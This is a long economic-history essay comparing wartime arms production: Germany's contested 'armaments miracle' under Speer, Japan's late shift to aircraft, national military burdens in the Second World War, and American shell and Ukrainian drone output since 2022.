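Germany had little slack, since unemployment had fallen below 4% in 1938. By 1941 it was spending more than half of its national income on the war, yet Goldsmith estimated that munitions output that year was the same as in 1940.

In the early years of the war, the German government took a great deal from consumers but got few weapons in return. In a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), Richard Overy explains why historians no longer believe, as the economists of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey did in 1945, that Hitler deliberately limited arms production because he expected short wars and wanted to spare civilians. Military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938/39 to 56 billion in 1940/41. By 1942 German consumption per head was 25% below its 1938 level, compared with a fall of 13% in Britain.

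Overy blames waste inside military industry. Officers kept changing designs to meet requests from the front, and the army preferred specialist tank makers and high technical standards to mass production. He points out that Britain, with a smaller economy and less steel and aluminium, made more of almost every major class of weapon than Germany between 1939 and 1942.

The contrast is smaller in Goldsmith's estimates, which put German munitions output well above Britain's in 1940 and only slightly below it in the next two years. Germany also spent a much larger share of its military budget on soldiers than Britain did. By Harrison's estimates, Germany spent 0.8 marks on munitions in 1941 for every mark of military pay, while Britain spent £3.40 for every pound. Germany's high military burden therefore produced few weapons partly because it was keeping a huge army in the field. Still, Germany's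 economy was a fifth larger than Britain's and had more metal, so it should have been able to do more than roughly match British munitions output.

### Speer and the official index

Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. According to his ministry's index, armaments output more than tripled by July 1944. The statistician Rolf Wagenführ estimated that the industry's workforce grew by only 30% over the same period, so output per worker would have more than doubled.

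The usual explanation for this "armaments miracle" is Speer's reorganisation. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, changed designs less often, and dropped finishing work such as polishing. It also made firms share their methods through committees. In May 1942 the government ordered a general switch to fixed-price contracts, which rewarded firms for cutting costs. Until then, many firms had received their costs plus a percentage, so higher costs meant higher profits.

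Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, give several reasons to distrust the index. Speer's staff chose January and February 1942, when output was low, as the starting point. They also counted equipment that factories had only repaired and weapons made in occupied countries. Output in occupied Poland nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. Wagenführ's workforce figures cover only Germany, so dividing the index by them exaggerates the growth in output per worker.

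### What the aircraft audits show

Budraß and his co-authors used annual audits of seven companies that made up about half of the German aircraft industry, which accounted for some 40% of armaments production. The industry's important reforms came before the war. The aviation ministry introduced fixed-price contracts in 1937, and in 1938 it told manufacturers to concentrate on a few types, above all the twin-engined Ju 88 bomber. Junkers, which had designed the plane, shared its methods with the other firms years before Speer's committees existed.

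Labour per plane then fell steeply as the firms gained experience. Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 hours for each Ju 88 in October 1939 and 15,300 in August 1941. Junkers needed about 7,000 by the end of its 1942/43 accounting year. About 40% of Junkers' employees were new in a typical year, so turnover was too high for individual workers to have done most of the learning, as at Boeing's Seattle plant. The auditors credited better production methods and assembly lines. At Siebel, a smaller firm, final assembly took 9 workers per plane in 1941 and 2.2 in 1943.

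Budraß and colleagues calculate that value added per worker rose by 17.3% in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2% in 1940 and 6% in 1941, but by less than 4% in each of the next two years. They conclude that productivity grew much faster before Speer took office than afterwards. However, these figures use current prices, and the state was cutting the price of aircraft as costs fell. Measured in hours per plane, productivity roughly doubled between August 1941 and 1943, which is much faster than 4% a year, though slower than in the two years before. The audits support the idea of continuous improvement, but they don't show that efficiency had almost stopped growing by 1942.

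More workers and machinery also raised output. Before 1941 the firms' workforces grew by an average of 24.5% a year and their buildings and equipment by 18.3%, and both kept growing afterwards. The published article, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009), identifies both learning and outsourcing as main sources of productivity growth. Hours per plane may therefore have fallen partly because work moved to other factories, as it did when American shipyards bought in components.

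The audits also contain examples of the waste that Overy describes. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg switched from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940 and to a different bomber in 1942, and its productivity fell after each change. In 1943 the aviation ministry told Henschel to prepare to build a new heavy fighter, then withdrew the order when the firm was almost ready. Henschel had to set up Ju 88 production again, which the ministry cancelled in 1944.

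Speer did not control aircraft production until March 1944, so the audits provide little evidence of his effect on army weapons. Output of the two can be roughly compared, however. Between 1941 and 1943 it rose 2.3-fold for combat aircraft, 2.8-fold for tanks and 3.4-fold for guns. Speer's reforms may explain some of the faster growth in army weapons, or their makers may simply have received more steel and labour.

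### Steel, forced labour and the surge of 1944

They did receive more steel, according to the historian Adam Tooze in *The Wages of Destruction*. Tank production held up under bombing in 1943 partly because Speer could supply it with extra steel from "secret sources". Tooze also thinks a shortage of materials explains the low output of the early war years. Overy disputes this because Germany had more metal than Britain.

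German aircraft production surged again in 1944. In February the aviation ministry and Speer's ministry set up a joint Fighter Staff with first claim on resources. Monthly output rose from 1,323 planes in February to 3,538 in September. Output grew less by weight than by number, since nearly 2,900 of the September planes were fighters, which are much lighter than bombers. Even so, total airframe weight doubled between February and July.

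As in Britain, a plane took about six months to make from raw material, so much of the growth up to July must have come from decisions made before the Fighter Staff existed. During 1943 the aviation ministry had obtained 560,000 more workers and started to expand engine production. That autumn it drafted a plan for 5,390 aircraft a month. Speer's officials called the plan unachievable, but adopted an almost identical one in the summer of 1944. Speer told journalists in June that aircraft makers had also received capacity from the tank industry.

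The surge depended heavily on coercion. A 72-hour week became normal in aircraft factories, and by March 1944 concentration camp prisoners made up 53% of the manual workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant. About 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's factory at Regensburg came from camps run by the SS. At least 20,000 people died in one of these camps, Flossenbürg, and its subcamps. From May 1944 the SS deported Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz, murdered most of them and sent others to forced labour, including in aircraft factories.

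### What evidence could settle the dispute?

Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the output and productivity figures for the whole armaments industry. They found that the unusual year was 1941, with no break in 1942. Output and productivity within Germany both fell in 1941, which they attribute to temporary disruption from outsourcing and new equipment. If they are right, growth measured from 1941 includes some recovery from that fall, and part of the later surge was a delayed return on earlier investment.

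Records from tank, gun and ammunition factories could test the explanations more directly. If Speer's reforms caused the surge, labour per weapon should have fallen faster after early 1942 than before, and faster than in aircraft plants. If a steel shortage limited production, each factory's output should have followed its steel supply, and the steel used per weapon should have changed little. Overy's argument implies that factories learned to make many more weapons from the same amount of metal. At Junkers, material costs per Ju 88 fell by 29% in two years, which fits his view, but cheaper components from suppliers could also explain the fall.

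National statistics are less useful for this purpose. Even *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016) relies on the Bombing Survey's output indices and Wagenführ's employment figures for the war years. On present evidence, investment, learning and extra resources explain most of the surge, and Speer's reforms probably contributed less.

### Japan's late shift to aircraft

In 1939 Japan was fighting only China, but it spent 22% of national income on the military, about the same share as Germany. The share had reached just 33% by 1942. It then rose by 43 percentage points in two years, nearly as much as the Soviet share rose between 1940 and 1942.

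Harrison blames the delay on the loss of imports. Japan was fairly poor and depended on foreign fuel and materials, which the Allied blockade increasingly cut off. Its conquests in Asia did not make up for this, because production there fell under occupation and the Japanese found it hard to extract what remained. Harrison does not think weak planning caused the delay, because the Japanese government had highly centralised control of the economy.

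Japan's military spending left 73% of national income for consumption, investment and civilian government in 1941, and 24% in 1944. With GDP slightly lower, this implies that the resources for these uses fell by about two-thirds. The true fall is uncertain because the shares are at current prices and nobody knows how weapon prices moved relative to others. But the cut was clearly severe, and by the end of the war the population was close to starvation. Aircraft and warships also took priority over equipment for the army. Tank output fell by two-thirds between 1942 and 1944, while aircraft output more than tripled.

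Japan's aircraft industry grew from a very small industry before the war into the country's largest manufacturing industry, according to Okazaki's *The supplier network and aircraft production in wartime Japan* (2011). His VoxEU column reports that the industry employed 1.5 million people by the end of the war. Monthly airframe production rose from 306 in January 1939 to 2,541 in May 1944.

Okazaki studied a plant in Nagoya where Mitsubishi built army planes. The company contracted out about a third of its aircraft work and opened offices in Osaka and Tokyo to find suppliers. Small firms could make ordinary machined parts, but bearings, electrical parts and springs came mainly from large firms. After the war the company told American investigators that these "special parts" had been the main limit on production. Okazaki's statistical estimates support this up to May 1942, but after that output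 was more closely related to the supply of ordinary parts.

### How the two economies collapsed

Real GDP fell by 29% in Germany and 24% in Japan in 1945, but those figures include the months after each country surrendered. Weapons output is a better measure of the decline during the war. Germany made about 2,840 combat aircraft a month in 1944 and 1,800 a month from January to April 1945. Japan's monthly average fell from 1,750 in 1944 to about 1,040 in the first eight months of 1945.

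German GDP was still rising in 1944, when war spending equalled about 75% of it. If Germany had simply devoted too much to the war, GDP should have begun to fall before the Allies broke into the country. Occupied countries helped Germany sustain both the spending and the growth. Hein Klemann, in another chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book, puts their contribution at less than 30% of German war spending. If it was close to 30% in 1943, the domestic economy bore war spending equal to roughly 50% of GDP that year, rather than 70%.

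Bombing alone did not bring the economy down either. Armaments output made no sustained progress for about seven months after the July 1943 raids on Hamburg, then rose by more than 40% by July 1944. The war destroyed 17% of German industrial buildings and equipment, but because of wartime investment the country ended the war with at least as much industrial capital as it had at the start. Harrison dates the collapse to when heavy bombing coincided with invasion from both east and west. The advancing armies also took resources that German factories could not replace. Germany lost the ore mines of southern Ukraine in February 1944, and by spring Soviet forces were threatening Romania, Germany's only source of imported petrol.

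Japan's decline began before heavy bombing. GDP fell slightly in 1943, and national airframe production peaked in May 1944. At the Nagoya plant, the supply of special parts started to fall after April 1944, which is consistent with a shortage of materials. In December an earthquake and American bombing destroyed many of the small suppliers around the city, and production there collapsed. The two disasters came too close together to separate their effects on output.

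The effects of blockade and overextension are harder to separate in Japan because each made the other worse. The economist Mançur Olson argued after the war that a blockaded country can usually find another way to meet an essential need, but only by using more labour and materials. By 1944 Japan had few resources left for this. The blockade probably started the decline, and overextension made it much harder for the economy to adapt.

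## Artillery shells and drones since 2022

In 1944 each of the main belligerents spent at least two-fifths of its output on the war. No large economy has come close since, so it is hard to know whether modern industry could still respond as it did then. The war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a partial test. It created urgent demand for 155 mm artillery shells, which Western armies have fired in much the same form for decades, and for small attack drones, which nobody mass-produced as weapons before the invasion.

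### What a 2020 study expected

Seventeen months before the invasion, Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, estimated how quickly American factories could replace the country's weapons in a long war. They worked at CSIS, a research institute in Washington. From budget documents they took two production rates for each weapon: what its plants make with one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the most they could make with their existing tools. The calculation was:

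years to replace the stock = L + (stock − L × normal rate) ÷ maximum rate

The stock of Apache helicopters was 639. Factories normally built 98 a year and could build at most 144, but output would take a year to rise. Building another 639 would therefore take 4.8 years, with 98 built in the first year and the remaining 541 over the next 3.8 years.

The average replacement time for 38 major weapons programmes was 8.4 years at the maximum production rate and 13.8 years at the normal rate. Going from one shift to three would in theory triple output, but most plants lacked the space and tools to do so. Missiles and munitions averaged 6.9 years. Trucks and other wheeled vehicles averaged 3.3 years, which fits the idea that industry can expand faster when civilian factories make similar products. Cancian and colleagues warned that American forces might have to fight for two to four years before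 industry could replace their losses.

The budget data were poor. Some officials seem to have simply tripled the normal rate, and one entry implied that a contractor could build 48 large navigation satellites a year. The researchers corrected or dropped the entries they found to be wrong. Their main estimates leave out new factories, which supplied much of the growth in the 1940s, so they apply only to the early years of a surge.

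### American shell output against its targets

American factories made about 14,000 shells a month before the invasion. At the start of 2023, the Pentagon planned to reach 20,000 by that spring and 40,000 by 2025, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Inventories*. It beat the first target. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* reports that the factories could supply more than 28,000 a month in 2023. Officials raised the 2025 target to 80,000 and then, according to Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*, to 100,000.

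The US Army aimed to make 155mm shells at a rate of 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Output had risen 2.6-fold in four years, or about 1.26x a year on average. Meeting the target on time would have required about 1.7x a year. By comparison, American output of explosives and ammunition rose 27-fold between 1940 and 1943.

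In February 2026 the Army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That is over 50% more than the inspector general found it was making in March.

The United States has sent Ukraine more than 3 million shells (Vandiver, 2026). At 36,000 a month, replacing them would take seven years even if American soldiers fired none in training.

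European factories also fell short at first. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but its members had delivered only about half by the deadline. However, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put the annual multiplier for combined American and European shell output at 1.7x, compared with about 1.0x before the war. If their figure covers roughly the same years, European output must have grown much faster than American output.

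### Why the shell plants fell behind

Some plants forge the steel bodies of shells, and others fill them with explosive and pack them. According to Army Times (2026), the inspector general called the supply of bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells. The table gives the figures for each forging plant from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

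| Plant | Shell bodies a month, planned | Shell bodies a month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Each month, these plants were making 10,000 more shell bodies than the Army was making finished shells. Some of the extra bodies may have gone into stock or to other buyers, but a later step could also have been holding up production. The filling plants had missed their own target, and the Army now expects them to handle 140,000 shells a month by December 2027.

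The failure at Mesquite was the most expensive. ProPublica reconstructed it from interviews with 36 people who worked for the company or the government. In 2022 General Dynamics was the only American maker of these shell bodies, and it made most of them in a century-old plant at Scranton. It could have copied Scranton's methods, but it proposed machines from Repkon, a Turkish company, that shape the steel by squeezing it as it spins. The Army was in a hurry, and Repkon had a production line ready to ship, but the line was meant for an older shell made from a different steel. The Army ordered three such lines without inviting other bids or first seeing the machines make the newer shell.

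The plant opened in May 2024. Former workers told ProPublica that its presses misshaped nearly every shell and that its robots kept catching fire. General Dynamics says this account misrepresents what happened, but the inspector general independently found that the plant had not made one acceptable shell body by March 2026. The inspector general put the cost to the Army at $469 million, and the Army later put it at $533 million. General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines and expects to start production in 2027. The Army has cut the plant's planned output to 20,000 a month.

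New plants also started badly in the 1940s. Willow Run delivered only 24 bombers in 1942, but 1,291 the next year. The larger difference is that the wartime government was expanding many plants at once, so one failure did little harm, whereas Mesquite alone was supposed to supply nearly a third of the shell bodies. Problems with upgrading old machinery at Scranton also left that plant 20,000 bodies a month short, a gap two-thirds the size of Mesquite's.

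Shells also need explosives and propellant, the charge that fires them from the gun. In May 2024 an Army official told Roaten that starting production of both was still a challenge (*Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). Congress had set aside $650 million for a plant to make TNT, the main explosive in the shells, and the Army's chief weapons buyer expected construction to take two years, according to an article republished by CNAS. The Army later gave a $435 million contract for a TNT factory to a company that Repkon's chief executive had co-founded.

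Companies worry, as aircraft makers did in 1940, that orders will stop when the fighting does. Mark Cancian, lead author of the 2020 study, told Federal News Network (2026) that missile makers don't want to build plants and then watch "the contracts dry up". Congress has allowed the Pentagon to sign multiyear contracts, which should help. Fear of losing orders probably explains why firms kept so little spare capacity before 2022, but it doesn't explain what happened at Mesquite, where the Army paid for the plant.

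Other ammunition programmes have had similar trouble. By late 2026 a contractor had delivered only 1.5% of the new tank shells it was due to supply between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces require (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Simon Kuznets made much the same complaint in 1942, and within two months the War Production Board forced a review of the whole wartime programme.

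### How the 2020 expectation fared

Missiles are a better test of the CSIS study than shells alone, because their makers began the war in very different positions. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compared four types of missile that the United States had sent to Ukraine. Production of the PAC-3 MSE, an advanced air defence missile, doubled between 2022 and 2024. Production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14%, although its maker had aimed to double it.

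The worst case was the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Army ordered replacements within weeks of getting the money in May 2022, but it had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. Some parts no longer existed, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon and the manufacturer did not expect deliveries before mid-2026.

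Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the war explain these differences better than emergency spending does. Four missiles are a small sample, and he did not choose them at random. But the pattern fits the American aircraft industry, which had a head start in 1941 thanks to British and French orders.

The warning of 2020 has proved mostly right, though it was a little too optimistic about shells. Four years after the invasion, the Army was still making fewer than the 40,000 shells a month it had once planned for 2025. In January 2023 CSIS estimated that rebuilding the stock would take about six years at that rate. CSIS assumed that the United States would send Ukraine no more shells than the million it had already given, which was less than a third of the eventual total. A later CSIS study, which PBS reported in 2026, found that replacing the advanced weapons used in the war with Iran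 would also take years. Cancian co-authored that study too, so it is not an independent check.

None of this tests a full mobilisation. American shell production since 2022 has been an urgent military programme, but hardly a prioritised sector in the wartime sense. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, or about $1.25 billion a year, which is less than one ten-thousandth of American GDP. Cancian and colleagues had assumed that Congress would use its emergency powers and provide enough money in a crisis. Congress loosened the contracting rules and voted billions of dollars, but the government did not convert civilian factories or halt car production.

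### Ukraine's drones

The typical Ukrainian attack drone is a small aircraft with four propellers and an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it using video from an onboard camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Denain and Rivière describe an industry that began in artisan workshops, without conventional factories, and grew to make over 2 million FPV drones a year.

President Volodymyr Zelensky promised in December 2023 that Ukraine would make a million drones in 2024, and many people doubted it. Officials later put output for 2024 at about 2.2 million. In July 2026 Zelensky said that the country was making 10 million a year and would reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Growth from 2.2 million to 10 million in two years means that output multiplied by about 2.1 each year, close to the rate for American military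 aircraft between 1941 and 1943.

These are a government's own wartime totals, and they count a cheap quadcopter and a long-range bomber drone as one each. The figure of 20 million is a target, which Ukraine says it could reach if its allies paid for the drones, according to Novinky's *Vyrobíme 20 milionů dronů ročně, když spojenci pomohou, slibují Ukrajinci*.

Deliveries are better evidence. In October 2026 the defence ministry said that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). The headline is wrong because receiving 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%, and because the figure covers one agency's deliveries rather than the country's production. Volunteers and army units also buy drones, so some of the rise may come from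 the agency taking over their purchases. Even so, deliveries probably could not have grown so much without a large increase in output.

Ukrainian drone workshops bought most of their motors, batteries, cameras and control boards from China, which already made them in enormous numbers for hobbyists and film crews. This made fast growth possible but left Ukraine dependent on a country with close ties to Russia. China has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023, and Ukrainian firms have begun to make more of the parts themselves.

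The army's needs also kept changing. When Russian jamming cut radio links to drones, makers switched frequencies and later controlled some drones through a long fibre-optic cable. When Russia sent more long-range attack drones against Ukrainian cities, workshops developed interceptors, costing under $2,000 each, to ram them. In the 1940s, officials froze designs because changes like these disrupted long production runs. Workshops that assemble drones by hand can adapt more easily because they have much less to rearrange.

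All this happened even though Ukraine's GDP fell by more than a quarter in 2022 and had recovered only part of the loss by 2025. As in the Soviet Union in 1942, weapons output rose while people had less of almost everything else. Ukraine also had help from abroad, including €1.2 billion that the European Union paid out on 7 October 2026. Powers reports that another €15.4 billion of the defence support available for that year was still unused. A shortage of money may well limit drone output, as the government says, but slow payments and contracts also seem to be part of the problem.

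### Why drones grew faster than shells

A drone is in some ways more complicated than a basic shell, which contains no motors, cameras or software. But the difficult parts of a drone come from other industries, which can supply far more than the war requires. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so 10 million drones use a tiny fraction of them. Nobody outside the arms industry needs shell bodies, so no civilian industry was already making them in large numbers. To double shell output, a country has to order heavy presses and build explosives plants, which each take years.

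Testing also slows shell production. A shell that bursts inside the gun can kill the crew, so a new plant has to show that its shells meet the Army's specifications before it can deliver any. If a cheap drone fails in flight, the pilot can launch another, so Ukraine could buy from many small makers and drop the unreliable ones, while the Army depended on a handful of approved plants.

Ukrainian drone makers could also be more certain of demand, because their army was using up drones every day. They needed little equipment that would be useless if orders stopped, whereas a shell-forging plant has to run for many years to repay its cost.

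The two countries also committed very different shares of their economies to the military. Ukraine's military spending was 34% of GDP in 2024, by SIPRI's estimate, and the American share was about a tenth of that. If a drone costs $500 on average, 10 million a year cost $5 billion, or 2–3% of Ukrainian GDP. The same share of American GDP would be well over $600 billion a year, about 500 times what the Army was spending on shells.

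More money would not have made the machines at Mesquite work. But a government that needed shells as badly as Ukraine needs drones would probably have ordered proven machines for several plants at once and accepted that some would later stand idle.

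## Where the extra output came from: the countries compared

Most of the growth in military spending in the Second World War came from increases in the military's share of GDP, or military burden. Multiplying the factor by which GDP grew by the factor by which the burden grew gives the growth in real military spending. The table does this for the five main war economies, using Harrison's figures. An asterisk marks burdens at current prices.

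| | Real GDP | Military burden | Real military outlays | Weapons output | Weapons growth ÷ outlay growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1941–43 | 1.28x | 3.9x (11% to 43%) | 5.0x | 8.4x | 1.7 |
| Britain, 1939–41 | 1.20x | 3.5x (15% to 53%)* | 4.2x | 3.1x | 0.7 |
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | 0.66x | 3.6x (17% to 61%) | 2.4x | about 3x | 1.3 |
| Germany, 1941–43 | 1.03x | 1.3x (52% to 70%) | 1.4x | 2.3x | 1.6 |
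| Japan, 1941–44 | 0.96x | 2.8x (27% to 76%)* | 2.7x | 3.0x | 1.1 |

The weapons figures for the United States, Germany and Japan are Goldsmith's. For Britain, *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison, 1989) revised a secret index that the Ministry of Production had compiled to follow progress week by week. The table compares the last quarter of 1939 with the average for 1941. The Soviet figure is inferred from Harrison's findings that output quadrupled between 1940 and 1944 and that in 1942 it was still a little over a quarter below its peak.

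In every country, the rising military burden (the share of GDP spent on the military) did more than GDP growth to multiply military outlays. If the American economy had not grown after 1941, the same rise in the burden would still have increased outlays 3.9-fold. Growth mattered much more to the rest of the economy, because it covered 63% of the additional outlays in the United States, 41% in Britain and 17% in Germany. Non-military GDP fell by 18% in the United States, and would have fallen by 36% without growth. It fell by about a third in Britain and Germany and by about two-thirds in Japan and the Soviet Union, although supplies from abroad softened the loss in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union.

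Using burdens at current prices probably introduces little error for Britain, because Harrison finds that the relative prices of war goods and consumer goods hardly changed. Nobody knows how they moved in Japan, and the Soviet case shows how large the error could be. Official figures at current prices show the Soviet burden only doubling between 1940 and 1942. After allowing for the fall in GDP, that would mean real outlays rose 1.3-fold, not 2.4-fold as in the table. If Japanese weapons also became cheaper relative to food, real outlays there rose more than 2.7-fold.

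### Why weapons and spending grew at different rates

Weapons output may have grown faster than military spending because governments bought more weapons for each soldier they paid. This explanation fits Germany better than the United States. The value of weapons produced per German serviceman rose by half between 1941 and 1943. In Harrison's estimates, the United States spent $3.70 on munitions for every dollar of military pay in 1941, but only $3.00 in 1943.

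Timing seems to explain much of the American difference. A government pays for factories, camps and half-finished work before it gets many weapons. American outlays grew roughly 32-fold between 1940, when the burden was about 2%, and 1943, while munitions output grew 25-fold. (The 2% is rounded, so 32 could easily be 25 or 40.) In Britain too, weapons output lagged behind outlays up to 1941, then nearly doubled in the next two years while outlays rose by only 9%. Measuring either country only in its later years would exaggerate how much it had learned to get more weapons for its money, because many of those weapons were the delayed result of earlier spending.

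Some of the difference may not be real. Goldsmith's figures imply that American munitions output grew 9.3-fold between 1941 and 1944, but Harrison cites another series that puts it at 6.7-fold. Outlays grew 5.6-fold over the same period, so with the slower series, munitions growth exceeds outlay growth by only a fifth.

Higher productivity in weapons plants can also contribute to the gap between weapons output and real outlays, but only to the extent that the deflator misses the resulting fall in prices. If the deflator fully reflects that a tank has become cheaper, the gain already appears as higher real outlays. The deflator could well have missed such price falls in the German figures, because Harrison had to convert war spending to constant prices with an index for government spending as a whole.

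### How much each country supplied itself

Foreign supplies complicate the comparison further. When the United States sent a tank to Britain under Lend-Lease, both governments counted it as military spending. Harrison therefore calculated two burdens for each country, one for what its war effort used, wherever it came from, and one for what its own economy supplied. Both are percentages of net national product, which deducts wear on buildings and machines, so they are higher than burdens measured against GDP.

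| | Used by the country's own war effort | Supplied by its own economy |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1944 | 47% | 54% |
| Britain, 1943 | 57% | 47% |
| Soviet Union, 1942 | 75% | 66% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 76% | 58% |
| Germany, 1943 | 76% | 60% |

Measured consistently, the American economy supplied a larger share of its output to the war than the British economy did, though British soldiers and workers used more relative to the size of their economy. Historians had generally thought that Britain mobilised the larger share. An influential comparison by the historian Berenice Carroll put the shares at 64% for Britain and 42% for the United States, but it used net income for Britain and gross income for the United States, and it counted the repayment of old British defence loans as war spending.

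Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany each had net imports that peaked at about a sixth of national income. Britain and the Soviet Union got these imports largely from allies, while Germany took them from conquered countries. The supplied-at-home column still overstates Germany's own contribution, since it includes the output of millions of foreign workers and prisoners whom the state had brought there by force.

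### Two or three fast years

The next table gives annual multipliers for weapons output. The Soviet figures use the defence industry's value added instead, because Goldsmith made his Soviet estimates in 1946, when most of the records were still secret.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Highest burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0x | 4.4x | 1.9x | 1.1x | 45% |
| Britain | 1.9x | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.0x | 55% |
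| Soviet Union | 1.6x | 2.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x | 61% |
| Germany | 1.0x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.3x | about 75% |
| Japan | 2.0x | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.3x | 76% |

No country doubled its output for more than three years in a row, and by 1944 output was growing by a third or less a year in every country. Growth had slowed by 1943 in the three Allied countries, where the burden had stopped or nearly stopped rising. Output kept growing for longer in Germany and Japan because they were still raising their burden.

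Weapons output kept growing after the burden levelled off. Britain's burden reached 53% in 1941 and hardly moved again, but quarterly munitions output more than doubled between early 1941 and early 1943. It then rose by only another 10% to its peak in the first quarter of 1944, and by the end of that year it had fallen by almost a fifth. The lag between spending and weapons output would explain some of the late growth, and so would the transfer of workers from building factories to working in them.

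### Shortage or enough weapons?

Output can stop growing because a country has run out of resources or because its armed forces have what they need. American output of tanks and self-propelled guns fell from 38,500 in 1943 to 20,500 in 1944, mainly because the armed forces wanted fewer. Over the same year GDP grew by 7%, combat aircraft output by more than a third, and total munitions output by about a tenth. An economy short of resources could have shifted them from tanks to aircraft, but its total output could hardly have grown at the same time. Donald Nelson, of the War Production Board, wrote in 1944 that there had been local shortages of workers but never an overall one. The United States was also the only major Ally that never directed workers into industrial jobs by law.

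Japanese tank output fell too, but in a shrinking economy where the military had to give up tanks to get aircraft and ships.

Britain was between these cases. Austin Robinson, the economist who designed the wartime munitions index, later told Harrison that officials could always have raised the total by making weapons nobody needed. Some of the decline in his index was deliberate. But Britain had also run out of people to move. Harrison estimates that it needed at least roughly one worker in the war industries and two in the civilian economy for every person in uniform. If the forces took more people, either the soldiers would lack weapons or the war workers would lack necessities. Churchill had already capped the army at two million in March 1941, and later raised the cap only to 2.4 million.

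The five countries' highest burdens, from 45% to 76%, therefore do not all reflect the same limit. The American economy never reached its limit. Germany and Japan passed 70% shortly before they collapsed, though invasion and blockade did much to cause the collapse. Britain sustained a burden of 52–55% for four years and the Soviet Union sustained 53–61% for three, both with help from abroad. A country under severe threat could probably sustain a burden of about 50–60% at most.

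### Who could mobilise

Harrison's explanation starts with income per head. A rich country needs fewer people to feed and clothe its population, so it can spare more for war. It also has the railways, offices and trained officials to find resources and move them. The table shows prewar income per head and the largest two-year rise in the burden.

| | GDP per head, 1938 (dollars at 1990 prices) | Largest two-year rise in the burden | Years |
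|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,134 | 31–32 points | 1941–43 |
| Britain | 5,983 | 38 points | 1939–41 |
| Germany | 5,126 | 29 points | 1939–41 |
| Italy | 3,244 | 15 points | 1939–41 |
| Japan | 2,356 | 43 points | 1942–44 |
| Soviet Union | 2,150 | 44 points | 1940–42 |

The two poorest countries, Japan and the Soviet Union, made the largest shifts, but only the Soviet Union is a real exception to Harrison's theory. The theory is better understood as one about how early a country can mobilise and how long it can keep going. Japan's shift came so late, and ended so quickly in collapse, that Harrison counts it as a failure.

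Poverty mattered mainly because of its effect on agriculture. When war cut off food imports, higher prices led British farmers to grow more. In poorer countries, peasants kept their grain once factories stopped making goods for them to buy, as Russian peasants had in the First World War. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, compares peasant farming to a neutral trading partner, which has no reason to sell to a customer who can no longer pay.

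Germany invaded eastern Europe partly for food, but it took as much food from France as from all of the occupied Soviet territory, and more industrial materials. It extracted 30–40% of national output from France, the Netherlands and Norway, and much less from the farming regions of the east.

Rich countries could also withstand more mistakes. In June 1917 a German minister complained that the army's production programme had left half-finished factories everywhere, with no coal or workers to run them. In March 1942 American officers warned of plants standing useless for lack of materials. Such waste helped to ruin the German war effort in the First World War but did little harm to the American one in the Second.

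The remaining factors were size and trade. A large territory usually contains more of the minerals and fuels that a war economy needs. But size alone was not enough. China's GDP was almost twice Japan's in 1938, yet its economy disintegrated after Japan attacked. Britain was smaller than Germany and depended heavily on imported food, but it made up for this because it was rich and could still trade by sea. Japan and Italy were also small, but they were poorer and short of fuel, and the Allied blockade cut off their imports. Italy's burden never rose above 23%.

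### How good is the statistical evidence?

Harrison tested the theory on both world wars. For 14 cases he measured how far the share of GDP that went to the government or the military rose in the first full year of fighting. His preferred equation is:

rise in share = −2.103 + 0.2788 × ln(income per head) − 0.177 × overseas + 0.316 × command − 0.027 × second war

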